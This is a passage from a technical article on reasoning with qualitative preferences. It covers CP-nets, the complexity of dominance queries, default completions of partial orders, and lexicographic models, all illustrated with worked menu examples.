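fish soup, white wine ≻ fish soup, red wine ≻ vegetable soup, red wine ≻ vegetable soup, white wine

Of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four meals, only this one satisfies the network, so the three answers determine a complete order without any rule for filling gaps.

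Now suppose the diner prefers white wine with either soup, so the wine preference no longer depends on the soup. This reverses the last comparison in the list. Fish soup with white wine is still best, and vegetable soup with red wine is now worst. The network doesn't determine the order of the other two meals, fish soup with red wine and vegetable soup with white wine, because the first has the better soup and the second has the better wine. Two rankings therefore satisfy the network, one for each order of that pair.

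The more complicated preference leaves less open, which seems odd. Both networks make exactly four direct comparisons, but the dependence connects them into a single route through all four meals. Without it, they form two separate routes from the best meal to the worst, each passing through one of the other two meals.

The same thing happens with three yes-or-no variables. Every such network compares 12 of the 28 pairs directly, and the rest of its comparisons follow by transitivity:

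| Network | Table entries | Pairs settled, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Dish, wine and dessert, none depending on another | 3 | 19 |
| Wine depends on dish; dessert is independent | 4 | 22 |
| Shirt depends on both jacket and trousers | 6 | 24 |
| Soup depends on main course; wine depends on soup | 5 | 27 |

The last two networks also come from *CP-nets*. In the outfit example, the wearer prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers. The wearer prefers a red shirt to a white one if the jacket and trousers have the same colour, and the reverse if they don't. This network needs the most answers but doesn't settle the most pairs, so a long chain of dependences settles more of them than several dependences that meet at one variable.

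### Why a dependence makes the parent matter more

In the soup example, the order ranks fish soup with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right wine, even though the diner never said that soup matters more than wine. Both meals have red wine, so the soup table applies and ranks fish soup higher, although red suits only the vegetable soup. Holding the wine equal therefore doesn't hold the quality of the match equal, and the diner who prefers fish soup "whatever the wine" has accepted a bad match to get it.

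A diner may well not notice this. Someone who says "I prefer fish soup" could be imagining each soup with its proper wine, and might choose vegetable soup if the only wine were red. A program can check by asking one question: which soup would the diner choose if both came with red wine? If the answer is vegetable soup, the soup table was wrong, because the preference about soup also depends on the wine.

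The priority of parents has limits. In the network with a main course, the diner prefers meat to fish, wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and matches the wine to the soup as before. The one pair it leaves open is this:

- Meat, vegetable soup and white wine. The main course is right, but the soup is wrong for the meat and the wine is wrong for the soup.
- Fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The main course is wrong, but the soup and the wine are right.

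Violating the preference for a parent variable is worse than violating the preference for one variable that depends on it, but may or may not be worse than violating the preferences for two. Stating which variables are more important, as TCP-nets allow, can determine which is worse in such cases.

The hidden priority also causes trouble with ties. Suppose a diner likes fish and meat equally, but wants white wine with fish and red with meat. These preferences are ordinary, but a CP-net in which only the wine depends on the dish can't represent them. With the wine held equal, fish and white wine would tie with meat and white wine, and fish and red wine would tie with meat and red wine. The diner also prefers fish and white to fish and red, and meat and red to meat and white. Together, these comparisons imply that fish and white wine is better than itself. A tie avoids this contradiction only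 if switching between the tied values changes no preference about another variable.

### Finding the best outcome

If the graph has no cycles (no variable depends on itself through a chain of arrows), the network always has at least one order that satisfies it and exactly one best outcome. A program finds that outcome with a single pass through the variables:

1. Arrange the variables so that parents come before the variables that depend on them.
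2. Go through them in this order, and give each variable its preferred value in view of the values already chosen for its parents.

For the diner whose tables appeared earlier (fish, cake, and white wine with fish but red with meat), the pass picks fish, then white wine, then cake, which gives t1. The pass works because a program could start from any other menu, make the same choices in the same order, and reach t1 without ever making the menu worse.

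The method also works if some values are already fixed. If the restaurant has only red wine, the program keeps the wine red and chooses the rest, which gives t3 (fish, red, cake). It doesn't switch to meat to suit the wine, because the dish is the parent of the wine.

*CP-nets* describes using this method to display medical records. A physician specifies how the parts of a record should appear together. The CT image is hidden at first, so the current X-ray appears with its regions marked. If a reader opens one quarter of the CT image, the program fixes that choice and runs the pass again. The X-ray then appears unmarked, with a summary of the notes beside it. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

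A restriction is harder to handle when it doesn't fix any value. If t1 sells out but fish, white wine and cake are each still available in other menus, the program has to compare the remaining menus, and the choice between t0 and t3 is open again.

### Proving that one outcome beats another

A dominance query asks whether one outcome beats another in every order that satisfies the network. The program answers it by looking for improving flips. An improving flip changes one variable to a value that its table ranks higher, while everything else stays the same. For the diner above, three flips lead from t6 to t1:

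t6 (meat, red, ice cream) → t7 (meat, red, cake) → t3 (fish, red, cake) → t1 (fish, white, cake)

Each step is an improvement, so the sequence proves that t1 beats t6. In a network without cycles, the converse also holds. If no sequence of improving flips leads from one outcome to another, some order that satisfies the network ranks the first outcome above the second.

The search can reach a dead end, as the outfit network shows. Suppose the query is whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt are preferred to a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Starting from the worse outfit, a program can change the jacket to black. The jacket and trousers now differ, so changing the shirt to white is an improvement, which completes the proof. But the program could equally have started by changing the trousers to black, which is also an improvement. It would then be stuck, because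 no later flip can turn the trousers white again. A variable may also have to change several times. For example, the shirt can go from red to white and back to red while the rest of the outfit improves.

Each flip must produce another complete outcome in the model, so missing outcomes can break a proof. Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat and white wine to red, but the kitchen serves fish only with white wine and meat only with red. Fish with white wine is better in both respects, but no single flip connects the two meals. Doyle and Wellman describe the same problem with people's height and weight, and suggest adding fictitious cases to connect the real ones. In the dinner example, a program can include fish with red wine as an outcome even though the kitchen doesn't serve it.

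### How hard these proofs are to find

Dominance queries closely resemble planning problems, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each table entry works like an action available only under certain conditions. For example, "change the wine from red to white" is available only if the dish is fish. Results about planning therefore help show how hard dominance queries are.

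Two kinds of difficulty matter here. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those where a program can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either kind. The results below are for yes-or-no variables, and those for networks without cycles assume a fixed limit on the number of parents:

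| Type of network | Difficulty of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Tree (each variable has at most one parent, and there are no cycles) | Time proportional to n² for n variables |
| Polytree (no loops, even if the direction of the arrows is ignored) | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Number of directed paths between any two variables bounded by a polynomial | NP-complete |
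| Any network without cycles | At least as hard as NP-complete problems; exact difficulty open in 2004 |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

All rows but the last come from *CP-nets*. Trees are easy because a program can work upwards from the variables at the ends of the branches without ever undoing a choice. Yet even in a simple chain of n variables, the shortest proof can need a number of flips proportional to n². If variables can have any number of parents, the shortest proof in a network without cycles may be exponentially long, so even writing it down could take too long.

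The result for cycles comes from Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. They convert arbitrary planning problems into dominance queries, and show that the difficulty remains even when the network is known to be consistent. Their networks consist of logical rules, which can be exponentially shorter than full tables. Half of the variables in their construction depend on all the others, so the result describes extreme cases rather than a typical menu. The result also means that dominance queries on networks without cycles can't be harder than PSPACE-complete problems.

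Some questions become even harder when they concern a group of people. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, study networks without cycles in which the number of paths is polynomially bounded. For these networks, checking whether one person prefers one outcome to another is NP-complete, and so is checking whether everyone in a group does or whether a majority does. But checking whether there is an outcome that no other outcome would beat in a majority vote is complete for a class one level above NP.

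A solver can be useful even if its worst case is slow. *CRISNER* (Santhanam, Basu and Honavar, 2015) presents a solver that answers dominance queries using a model checker, a program that finds which states a system can reach. In preliminary tests on a desktop computer, it took less than a minute on average for networks of up to 30 variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion outcomes, which would cover most menus and many product catalogues. The solver can also print the sequence of flips that justifies its answer. It slowed down quickly when variables had more than two values, and the developers had not yet run a systematic experiment.

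### Preferences that depend on each other

Cycles can be natural. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat with red wine and fish with white, and also prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, so the preferences for dish and wine depend on each other. The two matching meals each beat both mismatched meals, and the network leaves open which matching meal is better. No network without cycles gives the same result. The network can also represent a diner who likes fish and meat equally but cares about the match, although it can't express that the two matching meals tie.

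Other cycles are contradictory. Suppose someone wants white wine with fish and red with meat, but wants meat with white wine and fish with red. Starting from fish and red wine, improving flips lead to fish and white wine, then meat and white wine, then meat and red wine, and then back to fish and red wine, so every meal would be better than itself. Each table looks reasonable on its own, so a program has to examine the whole network to find the contradiction. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that this check is PSPACE-complete too. Even deciding whether a network with cycles has an unbeaten outcome is NP-complete.

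*CP-nets* mostly sets cycles aside, partly because its authors found it hard to think of realistic examples in several domains. It also suggests merging variables that depend on each other. A program could treat dish and wine as one variable with four values, but the standard definition then requires the diner to rank all four. The diner therefore has to compare the two matching meals, which the network with cycles did not rank against each other.

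Requiring networks to have no cycles also rules out many possible preferences. Of the 24 strict rankings of four dish-and-wine combinations, 16 satisfy some network without cycles. The other eight put both matching combinations above both mismatched ones, or the reverse. Goldsmith and colleagues note that as the number of variables grows, the rankings that satisfy such a network become an exponentially small share of all rankings.

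### A full list from a weaker question

An ordering query asks for less than a dominance query. It asks only whether a program may put one outcome above another without contradicting the network. In a network without cycles, a program can always get a "yes" for at least one of the two directions, in time proportional to the number of variables:

1. Find the variables on which the two outcomes differ, and keep only those whose parents, parents' parents and so on all have the same values in both outcomes.
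2. If one outcome has the better value on every variable kept, put it above the other.
3. If each outcome is better on at least one of them, either order is allowed for this pair.

*CP-nets* proves that the placements from step 2 never form a cycle, so a program can sort any set of outcomes by following them and choosing arbitrarily where they leave the order open. The resulting order agrees with every comparison that the network settles. Sorting m outcomes with n variables takes time proportional to nm², even in networks where a single dominance query could take far too long.

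For a shop that wants to show its products in a sensible sequence, this may be all it needs. But the list also contains comparisons that the customer never made. The diner who wants fish, cake and a matching wine has settled 22 of the 28 pairs of menus, and 14 different strict lists agree with those 22. Two of them are:

| Place | Dish and wine take priority | Dessert takes priority |
|---|---|---|
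| 1 | t1 (fish, white, cake) | t1 (fish, white, cake) |
| 2 | t0 (fish, white, ice cream) | t3 (fish, red, cake) |
| 3 | t3 (fish, red, cake) | t7 (meat, red, cake) |
| 4 | t2 (fish, red, ice cream) | t5 (meat, white, cake) |
| 5 | t7 (meat, red, cake) | t0 (fish, white, ice cream) |
| 6 | t6 (meat, red, ice cream) | t2 (fish, red, ice cream) |
| 7 | t5 (meat, white, cake) | t6 (meat, red, ice cream) |
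| 8 | t4 (meat, white, ice cream) | t4 (meat, white, ice cream) |

These lists differ on all six open pairs. If t1 sells out, one leads to fish with white wine and ice cream, and the other to fish with red wine and cake. The second list even ranks meat with the wrong wine above fish with the right wine when only the meat comes with cake, and the diner's answers don't rule this out.

Some additions are choices even though they don't look like it. The network with a main course left one pair of meals unordered because one meal had the wrong main course and the other had two smaller faults. The two meals have the same soup but differ in main course and wine. Step 1 of the test ignores the wine because the main course affects it indirectly, so the test always ranks the meal with meat higher. An order that ranks the other meal higher would satisfy the network equally well.

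A program could mark which comparisons come from the person by running a dominance query on each pair. This is trivial for the diner's eight menus and remains practical in larger tree-structured networks. In a densely connected network, a program can still produce a complete list quickly, but it may not be able to determine in reasonable time which parts of the list follow from the person's answers.

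## Ranking each outcome as high or as low as the statements allow

A program that sorts menus from a CP-net has to choose arbitrarily wherever the network leaves the order open, unless it applies one assumption to every menu. It might assume that a menu is good unless a statement lowers its rank, or poor unless a statement raises it. Either assumption can produce a total preorder, but the two results may differ a lot.

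### Two default assumptions

Suppose a diner says only "with fish, I prefer white wine to red". The highest-rank and lowest-rank completions both rank t0 and t1 (fish with white wine) above t2 and t3 (fish with red). They differ on the four meat menus, which the statement doesn't mention. The highest-rank completion puts each menu on the highest level the statement allows, so the meat menus share the top level with fish and white wine. The lowest-rank completion puts each menu on the lowest level allowed, so the meat menus share the bottom level with fish and red wine.

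The literature has several names for each:

| | Highest-rank completion | Lowest-rank completion |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Good unless a statement pushes it down | Poor unless a statement lifts it up |
| Technical name | Minimal specificity, or the least specific order | Maximal specificity, or the most specific order |
| Informal names | Optimistic reasoning; gravitation towards the ideal | Pessimistic reasoning; gravitation towards the worst |
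| Usual partner | The optimistic reading | The pessimistic reading |

The terms "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are confusing here because they name both readings and completions. A reading determines what a statement requires, and a completion then ranks the menus whose positions those requirements leave open.

The highest-rank completion goes back to System Z, which Judea Pearl published in 1990 for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly" and "penguins are birds that don't fly". System Z assumes every situation is as normal as the rules allow. Birds that fly are fully normal, birds that don't fly (including penguins) are one level down, and flying penguins are lower still. A program that knows only that an animal is a bird concludes that it flies, and withdraws that conclusion if it learns the animal is a penguin. Preference researchers replaced "normal" with "good".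 The optimistic order for Kaci's diner, who prefers fish to meat but meat to fish with red wine, has the same three levels: fish with white wine, then all the meat menus, then fish with red wine.

The technical names come from the specificity principle, which da Silva Neves and Kaci credit to a 1983 paper by Ronald Yager on the theory of evidence. Information is more specific if it rules out more. Under the principle of minimal specificity, a program rules out only what the information excludes. Ciaccia and colleagues use a different specificity rule, in which a narrow statement overrides a broad one.

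The lowest-rank completion comes from Benferhat, Dubois, Kaci and Prade (2002), in *Bipolar possibilistic representations*. They distinguish two kinds of information. For example, when someone estimates house prices in an area, general rules limit what a house can cost, and any price within the limits is possible as far as anyone knows. Reports of actual sales show which prices are certainly possible. A program should treat each price as being as possible as the rules allow, but when it works from reports, it should treat each price as only as possible as the reports guarantee, so a price that nobody has reported has no guaranteed possibility. Benferhat and colleagues derive both defaults from one principle of minimal commitment, "do not represent more information than you have".

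This principle doesn't determine which default a program should use for "fish over meat", because the remark could be either kind of information. If the diner means to reject meat, the highest-rank completion fits, since the diner hasn't objected to anything else. The lowest-rank completion fits a diner who is asking for fish and nothing else. People may also tolerate an option without wanting it, so *Bipolar possibility theory in preference modeling* records what they reject separately from what they desire.

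### Building the order from the top

The main worked example in this literature, from da Silva Neves and Kaci, has three statements:

| Label | Statement | Preferred side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | Fish over meat | t0, t1, t2, t3 | t4, t5, t6, t7 |
| Combination | Red wine and cake over white wine and ice cream | t3, t7 | t0, t4 |
| Fish wine | Fish with white wine over fish with red | t0, t1 | t2, t3 |

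Under the optimistic reading, the best menu on the preferred side must beat the best menu on the other side. The program builds the highest-rank completion from the top level down:

1. Find every unplaced menu that is not on the other side of any remaining statement, and put these menus on the next level.
2. If there are none, stop, because the statements contradict one another.
3. Remove every statement that has a menu from its preferred side on the new level.
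4. Repeat until every menu has a level.

Step 3 works because a menu on the preferred side of the statement now ranks above every menu on the other side that has not yet been ranked. The statement is therefore satisfied and no longer limits how high any remaining menu can rank.

| Level | Menus | Statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | t1 | Dish, fish wine |
| 2 | t2, t3, t5, t6, t7 | Combination |
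| 3 | t0, t4 | |

At the start, t1 (fish, white wine, cake) is the only menu that is not on the less preferred side of any statement. Placing it satisfies the dish and fish-wine statements, which leaves only the combination statement. Only t0 and t4 are on the less preferred side of that statement, so the other five menus go on level 2. Two of these, t3 and t7, satisfy the combination statement, so t0 and t4 can then be placed.

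No menu could be ranked higher without violating a statement. If t5 (meat, white wine, cake) were ranked level with t1, for example, the best meat menu would tie with the best fish menu, and the dish statement would be false.

### Building the order from the bottom

Under the pessimistic reading, the worst menu on the preferred side must beat the worst menu on the other side. The program builds the lowest-rank completion from the bottom level up:

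1. Find every unplaced menu that is not on the preferred side of any remaining statement, and put these menus on the next level up.
2. If there are none, stop, because the statements contradict one another.
3. Remove every statement that has a menu from its other side on the new level.
4. Repeat until every menu has a level.

| Level | Menus | Statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (worst, placed first) | t4, t5, t6 | Dish, combination |
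| 2 | t2, t3, t7 | Fish wine |
| 1 (best, placed last) | t0, t1 | |

The outcome t0 (fish, white wine, ice cream) is on the worst level of the highest-rank completion and the best level of the lowest-rank completion. If t1 sells out, a program using the lowest-rank completion recommends t0, while a program using the highest-rank completion recommends almost any other outcome instead.

Much of this disagreement comes from the two readings and the small number of levels. Under the optimistic reading, t1 must rank above both t3 and t7, and the better of those two must rank above t0, so t0 can be no higher than third from the top. Under the pessimistic reading, t0 must rank above the worse of t2 and t3, which must in turn rank above the worst meat menu, so t0 can be no lower than third from the bottom. Each method places t0 exactly at its limit, and both orders have only three levels, so t0 ends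 up in the last level under the optimistic reading and in the first under the pessimistic one.

### The same statements with everything else equal

The ceteris paribus reading gives a better view of what the default does, because the reading can stay fixed while the default changes. It produces eight comparisons:

- The dish statement holds wine and dessert equal: t0 ≻ t4, t1 ≻ t5, t2 ≻ t6 and t3 ≻ t7.
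- The combination statement mentions wine and dessert, so it holds only the dish equal: t3 ≻ t0 and t7 ≻ t4.
- The fish-wine statement mentions dish and wine, so it holds only the dessert equal: t0 ≻ t2 and t1 ≻ t3.

Four of these comparisons form the chain t1 ≻ t3 ≻ t0 ≻ t2 ≻ t6. Another chain is t3 ≻ t7 ≻ t4. Menu t5 appears in only one comparison, below t1. The stated comparisons and those that follow by transitivity settle 17 of the 28 pairs, and 63 strict rankings agree with this partial order.

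To complete this order, a program treats each comparison as a separate statement about two menus. It places a menu once every menu that beats it has a level when working from the top, or once every menu it beats has a level when working from the bottom.

| Level | Highest-rank completion | Lowest-rank completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | t1 | t1 |
| 2 | t3, t5 | t3 |
| 3 | t0, t7 | t0 |
| 4 | t2, t4 | t2, t7 |
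| 5 (worst) | t6 | t4, t5, t6 |

Both orders have five levels, and t0 is on the middle level in each. The menu t5 now moves the most, from a tie for second place in one order to a tie for last in the other. The statements barely constrain t5, so its position depends almost entirely on the default.

The two completions rank three of the 11 open pairs in opposite ways (t5 against t0, t2 and t7). In seven other pairs, one completion ties the two outcomes and the other ranks one higher. They agree only that t7 (meat, red wine, cake) is better than t6 (meat, red wine, ice cream). This agreement isn't evidence of what the diner wants, because the diner has never said that cake is better than ice cream with meat and red wine, and some orders that satisfy all three statements rank t6 higher.

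### No solution under the strong reading

Under the strong reading, the dish statement puts t0 above t7, while the combination statement puts t7 above t0. Da Silva Neves and Kaci give this contradiction as the reason no order works. The combination statement also contradicts the fish-wine statement, because the two rank t0 and t3 in opposite orders. An order would therefore become possible if the combination statement were dropped, but not if only the dish statement were.

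The method for building the order from the top needs one change for strong statements. The program can remove a statement only after placing every menu on the statement's preferred side, rather than just one. Here it places t1 and then cannot continue, because each of the other seven menus is on the less preferred side of some remaining statement.

Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, suggest a fallback for such cases. The program keeps the levels it has already built and puts everything else on one final level. In this example, t1 would come first and the other seven menus would tie. The program could still recommend t1, but if t1 sold out, it could not choose among the others. They present this as only one possibility and leave contradictory preferences to further research.

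### When a weak reading gives a strong result

With the dish statement alone, the optimistic reading requires only that the best menu has fish, but the highest-rank completion assigns every menu a level. It puts all four fish menus on level 1, because the statement doesn't require any of them to rank lower, and all four meat menus on level 2. It would give the same ranking under the strong reading.

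The ceteris paribus reading and the pessimistic reading with the lowest-rank completion also give this order. With a single statement of this kind, a program's designer could therefore switch between the four readings without changing the order.

A second statement can make the strong and optimistic readings give different orders. If the diner adds that white wine is better than red with fish, the strong reading ranks fish with white wine first, fish with red wine second and meat third. Under the optimistic reading, the highest-rank completion has only two levels. Fish with white wine is on top, and fish with red wine now ties with all the meat menus. Fish with white wine is enough to satisfy the dish statement, so the other fish menus no longer have to rank above meat.

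### When a new statement reverses a conclusion

Because the optimistic reading asks for so little, many of the comparisons in its completed order come from the default, and new statements can cancel them. Here is what happens to t0 (fish, white wine, ice cream) and t7 (meat, red wine, cake) as the diner makes the three statements one by one:

| Statements so far | Levels, from best to worst | t0 and t7 |
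|---|---|---|
| Dish | t0 t1 t2 t3, then t4 t5 t6 t7 | t0 is better |
| Dish, combination | t1 t2 t3, then t0 t4 t5 t6 t7 | They tie |
| Dish, combination, fish wine | t1, then t2 t3 t5 t6 t7, then t0 t4 | t7 is better |

This reasoning is non-monotonic because the program concludes that t0 is better than t7, then withdraws that conclusion, and finally concludes that t7 is better than t0, even though the diner never retracts a statement.

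The fish-wine statement favours fish with white wine, yet adding it in the last step puts a menu with fish and white wine (t0) below one with meat and red wine (t7). The statement moves t3 (fish, red wine, cake) down from level 1 to level 2. The combination statement requires the better of t3 and t7 to rank above t0. Since neither is now higher than level 2, t0 must drop to level 3, while t7 stays on level 2.

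The diner's statements don't require this reversal, and the program's choices at every stage would have been guesses. An order that starts with t1, t3 and t0 and ties the other five menus below them satisfies all three statements and keeps t0 above t7.

The ceteris paribus and strong readings limit this problem because they turn statements into comparisons between particular menus. As long as the statements remain consistent, new ones can't remove any of those comparisons and can only change the rankings that the completion fills in. For example, the ceteris paribus reading with the highest-rank completion also ranks t0 above t7 after the dish statement alone, but ties them after all three statements. t0 stays above t4 throughout because the dish statement compares those two directly.

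### Why there is only one result

Under the optimistic reading, the highest-rank completion is unique because a program can combine any two orders that satisfy the statements. Number the levels from the top, starting at 1, and give each menu the smaller of its two level numbers. Suppose the best fish menu is on level a₁ in one order and a₂ in the other, and the best meat menu is on levels b₁ and b₂. The dish statement requires a₁ < b₁ and a₂ < b₂. It follows that

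min(a₁, a₂) < min(b₁, b₂),

so the combined order satisfies the statement too. The same argument works for every other statement. If there were two different highest-rank completions, combining them would put some menu higher than one of them does, so that one would not have been a highest-rank completion after all.

The lowest-rank completion is unique under the pessimistic reading for the same reason, with the levels numbered from the bottom. Kaci and van der Torre's formal definition numbers the levels from the top for both completions. Taken literally, this definition would make an order more specific if its bottom level were split for no reason. Their algorithm avoids this by building the order from the bottom.

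Pairing each reading with the other completion can produce several equally good orders instead of one. Under the optimistic reading, "fish over meat" requires at least one fish menu to rank above all the meat menus. The lowest-rank completion would put one fish menu at the top and everything else at the bottom, but the top menu could be t0, t1, t2 or t3, so there are four equally good results. The highest-rank completion has the same problem with the pessimistic reading, since any of the four meat menus could be the one at the bottom.

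The strong and ceteris paribus readings work with both completions because they compare particular menus. If x ranks above y in two orders, x still ranks above y when each menu takes the higher of its two levels, and also when each takes the lower.

The opportunistic reading works with neither the highest-rank nor the lowest-rank completion, because it requires only that some fish menu beats some meat menu. The highest-rank completion would require choosing which meat menu to lower, and the lowest-rank completion would require choosing which fish menu to raise. Kaci and van der Torre leave this reading out of their framework because nobody had extended the specificity principle to cover it.

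The order is unique, so two programs with the same statements, reading and default will produce the same one. This makes a program predictable, but it doesn't make its order more likely to match the diner's preferences.

### What the defaults cost

Both defaults create ties between outcomes that the statements don't compare. In the optimistic order for the three statements, 11 of the 28 pairs tie, including t3 (fish, red wine, cake) and t6 (meat, red wine, ice cream). The diner never said these two were equally good. They share a level because nothing in the statements required either to be lower. The finished order doesn't show which ties reflect real indifference, so a program that needs this information has to keep the original statements.

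A menu's worst feature can also prevent its good ones from affecting its rank. The diner prefers t0's fish to t4's meat, but both menus are on the bottom level of the same order because both combine white wine with ice cream. Researchers in non-monotonic reasoning call this the drowning problem. System Z, for example, treats penguins as abnormal birds because they don't fly, so it can't conclude that they have wings, even with the rule that birds have wings.

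The problem is worst for people who state several simple preferences. Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, white wine to red, and cake to ice cream. The usual pairings of reading and default give these results:

| Level | Optimistic, highest-rank | Pessimistic, lowest-rank | Ceteris paribus, either default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | t1 | All except t6 | t1 |
| 2 | All except t1 | t6 | t0, t3, t5 |
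| 3 | | | t2, t4, t7 |
| 4 (worst) | | | t6 |

The optimistic order puts the perfect menu, t1, alone at the top, but it ranks t0, where only the dessert is wrong, level with t6, where everything is wrong. If t1 sells out, a program using this order has no basis for choosing among the remaining menus. The pessimistic order puts a menu at the top if it has even one good feature, so a program using it could recommend t4 (meat, white wine, ice cream) while t1 was available.

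The ceteris paribus order works much better here because it ranks outcomes by how many features are wrong. But it treats a wrong dish and a wrong dessert as equally bad, which the diner never said. Someone who cares mostly about the dish would prefer t2, which has two faults, to t5, which has one.

The choice of default can also change a decision. Kaci and van der Torre apply both completions to a dispute about whether to watch a football match the night before an exam. Each argument promotes one or more values. The preferences are health over short-term pleasure, education over enjoyment, and social life over being alone. When two arguments attack each other, the higher-ranked one wins, and if they tie, each defeats the other.

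One argument is that the person should prepare for the exam, which promotes education. Another is that the person should watch the match to discuss it with friends, which promotes enjoyment and social life. The highest-rank completion ranks the argument about friends below the one about the exam because the argument about friends promotes enjoyment, so the program accepts the arguments against watching. The lowest-rank completion puts the argument about friends at the top level because it promotes social life. The two arguments then tie, and the program accepts neither.

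As in the menu example, the two completions put one item at opposite ends of the order. The item is an argument for sending children to school, which here promotes both education and short-term pleasure. The highest-rank completion puts it at the bottom because of the value that counts against it, while the lowest-rank completion puts it at the top because of the value that counts in its favour. The choice of default therefore matters most for items with both good and bad features.

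Kaci and van der Torre show that the calculation takes polynomial time in the number of items and preferences. But the basic method has to place every outcome, which becomes impractical with many variables. Benferhat and colleagues note that a program can instead work with logical formulas, which describe many outcomes at once.

### Statements of different kinds

So far, each calculation has used one reading for all the statements, but a person may intend different readings for different statements. For example, a diner who avoids meat may prefer every fish menu to every meat menu, but mean by "red wine and cake over white wine and ice cream" only that the best menu with red wine and cake is better than the best menu with white wine and ice cream.

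Kaci and van der Torre study sixteen kinds of preference statement and show which kinds a program can combine. They find that each default gives a unique order for eight kinds, and they provide efficient algorithms for both defaults. The two groups of eight overlap, so some kinds work with either default and others with neither. An earlier version appeared as *Algorithms for a Nonmonotonic Logic of Preferences* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2005).

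Strong statements belong to both groups because a program can translate them into either optimistic or pessimistic statements. In *Preference-based argumentation*, Kaci and van der Torre prove that a strong statement is equivalent to a set of optimistic statements, one for each item on the preferred side. For example, "Every fish menu beats every meat menu" becomes "t0 over meat", "t1 over meat", "t2 over meat" and "t3 over meat". The strong statement is also equivalent to a set of pessimistic statements, one for each item on the other side, starting with "fish over t4" and "fish over t5".

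This makes it possible to give the diner's three statements different strengths. Suppose the fish-wine statement is strong and the other two are optimistic. The program replaces the strong statement with "t0 over fish and red wine" and "t1 over fish and red wine", then builds the order from the top as before:

| Level | Menus |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | t1 |
| 2 | t5, t6, t7 |
| 3 | t0, t4 |
| 4 (worst) | t2, t3 |

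All three statements are true in this order, although no order could satisfy them if all three were strong. But the stronger wine preference also puts menus t2 and t3 below every meat menu, even though the diner prefers fish to meat. The optimistic dish statement allows this because it requires only t1 to be better than the meat menus.

A program can't translate optimistic and pessimistic statements into each other in this way. *Reasoning With Various Kinds of Preferences* instead considers building one order from the top and another from the bottom, then merging them. A cautious merger could rank one menu above another if at least one order does and the other doesn't reverse them. For the optimistic and pessimistic orders built from the original three statements, this rule puts t1 first, then t2, t3 and t7, then t5 and t6, and finally t4. Menu t0 comes below t1 and above t4 but is incomparable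 with the other five, so the result is no longer a total preorder.

*Preference-based argumentation* does not settle how to handle a mixture of optimistic and pessimistic statements, but suggests drawing conclusions from each order separately and checking which hold in both. In the football example, the two completions would agree on only three of the eight arguments, and none of those three supports either watching or skipping the match.

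## Completing an order with priorities, scores or the nearest full order

The highest-rank and lowest-rank completions rely on a default about outcomes. Other methods instead assume that the person considers features in order of priority, adds up points, or resembles other people. One can also look for the full order that would change the person's choices least.

The same diner can show what each method adds. This diner prefers fish to meat, white wine to red, and cake to ice cream, each with everything else equal. These statements rank one menu above another if it has all of the other's favourites and at least one more. That settles 19 of the 28 pairs and leaves nine open:

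| Open pairs | Menus, with their favourites |
|---|---|
| t0–t3, t0–t5, t3–t5 | t0 (fish, white wine), t3 (fish, cake), t5 (white wine, cake) |
| t2–t4, t2–t7, t4–t7 | t2 (fish), t4 (white wine), t7 (cake) |
| t0–t7, t3–t4, t5–t2 | Two favourites against the remaining one |

### Letting less important features vary

A diner can settle some of these pairs by making a stronger statement. Cornelio, Loreggia and Saraswat (2015), in *Logical conditional preference theories*, contrast "I prefer fish to meat, all else being equal" with "I prefer fish to meat, no matter what the dessert is", and write such statements as rules. The first ranks (fish, X) above (meat, X), with the same dessert X on both sides. The second, stronger statement ranks (fish, X) above (meat, Y), where the desserts may differ.

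The stronger version also ranks t2 (fish, red wine, ice cream) above t7 (meat, red wine, cake), a pair that the ordinary version does not rank. Dessert is less important than the dish in the stronger version, because no dessert can make up for having meat when the wine is the same.

Wilson, in *Efficient Inference for Expressive Comparative Preference Languages*, uses a general form for such statements:

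p > q ‖ T

Here p and q are descriptions, and T lists the variables held equal, much like van Benthem and colleagues' lists of facts. "Fish > meat ‖ {wine}" lets the dessert differ, while "fish > meat ‖ {wine, dessert}" is the usual ceteris paribus statement. If p and q describe complete menus and T is empty, the statement records a single choice.

A statement of this kind can also compare options that differ in several features. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, describe a traveller who prefers city 3 to city 1 and, when leaving now, prefers flying to driving. These preferences don't determine whether flying to city 1 is better than driving to city 3. The traveller would rather fly to city 1, and can add one more statement to say so.

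### Comparing the most important feature first

A lexicographic order ranks two outcomes by the most important variable on which they differ, as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter that differs. A lexicographic model lists the variables in order of importance and ranks the values of each.

A program usually doesn't know which list describes the person. Wilson argues against completing preferences with a single order or utility function, because this would involve so many arbitrary choices that the result would be very unlikely to match the person's actual preferences. The program can instead accept a comparison only if it holds in every lexicographic model that fits the statements.

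For the diner with three favourites, six lists fit, one for each order of dish, wine and dessert. They disagree about all nine open pairs. Suppose the diner now makes two choices:

- t0 (fish, white wine, ice cream) over t5 (meat, white wine, cake). The wine is the same, so the dish must come before the dessert.
- t3 (fish, red wine, cake) over t5. The dessert is the same, so the dish must come before the wine.

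The dish is therefore most important, and both remaining lists put t2 (fish, red wine, ice cream) above t5. Without the assumption about priorities, the ceteris paribus statements and the two choices do not determine the order of t2 and t5.

The assumption can also produce mistakes. Wilson (2014), in *Preference Inference Based on Lexicographic Models*, gives an example with three pieces of information about hotels:

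- The user prefers a luxury hotel in the city centre without a pool to a medium-quality hotel outside the centre with one.
- The system assumes that a pool is at least as good as no pool, everything else being equal.
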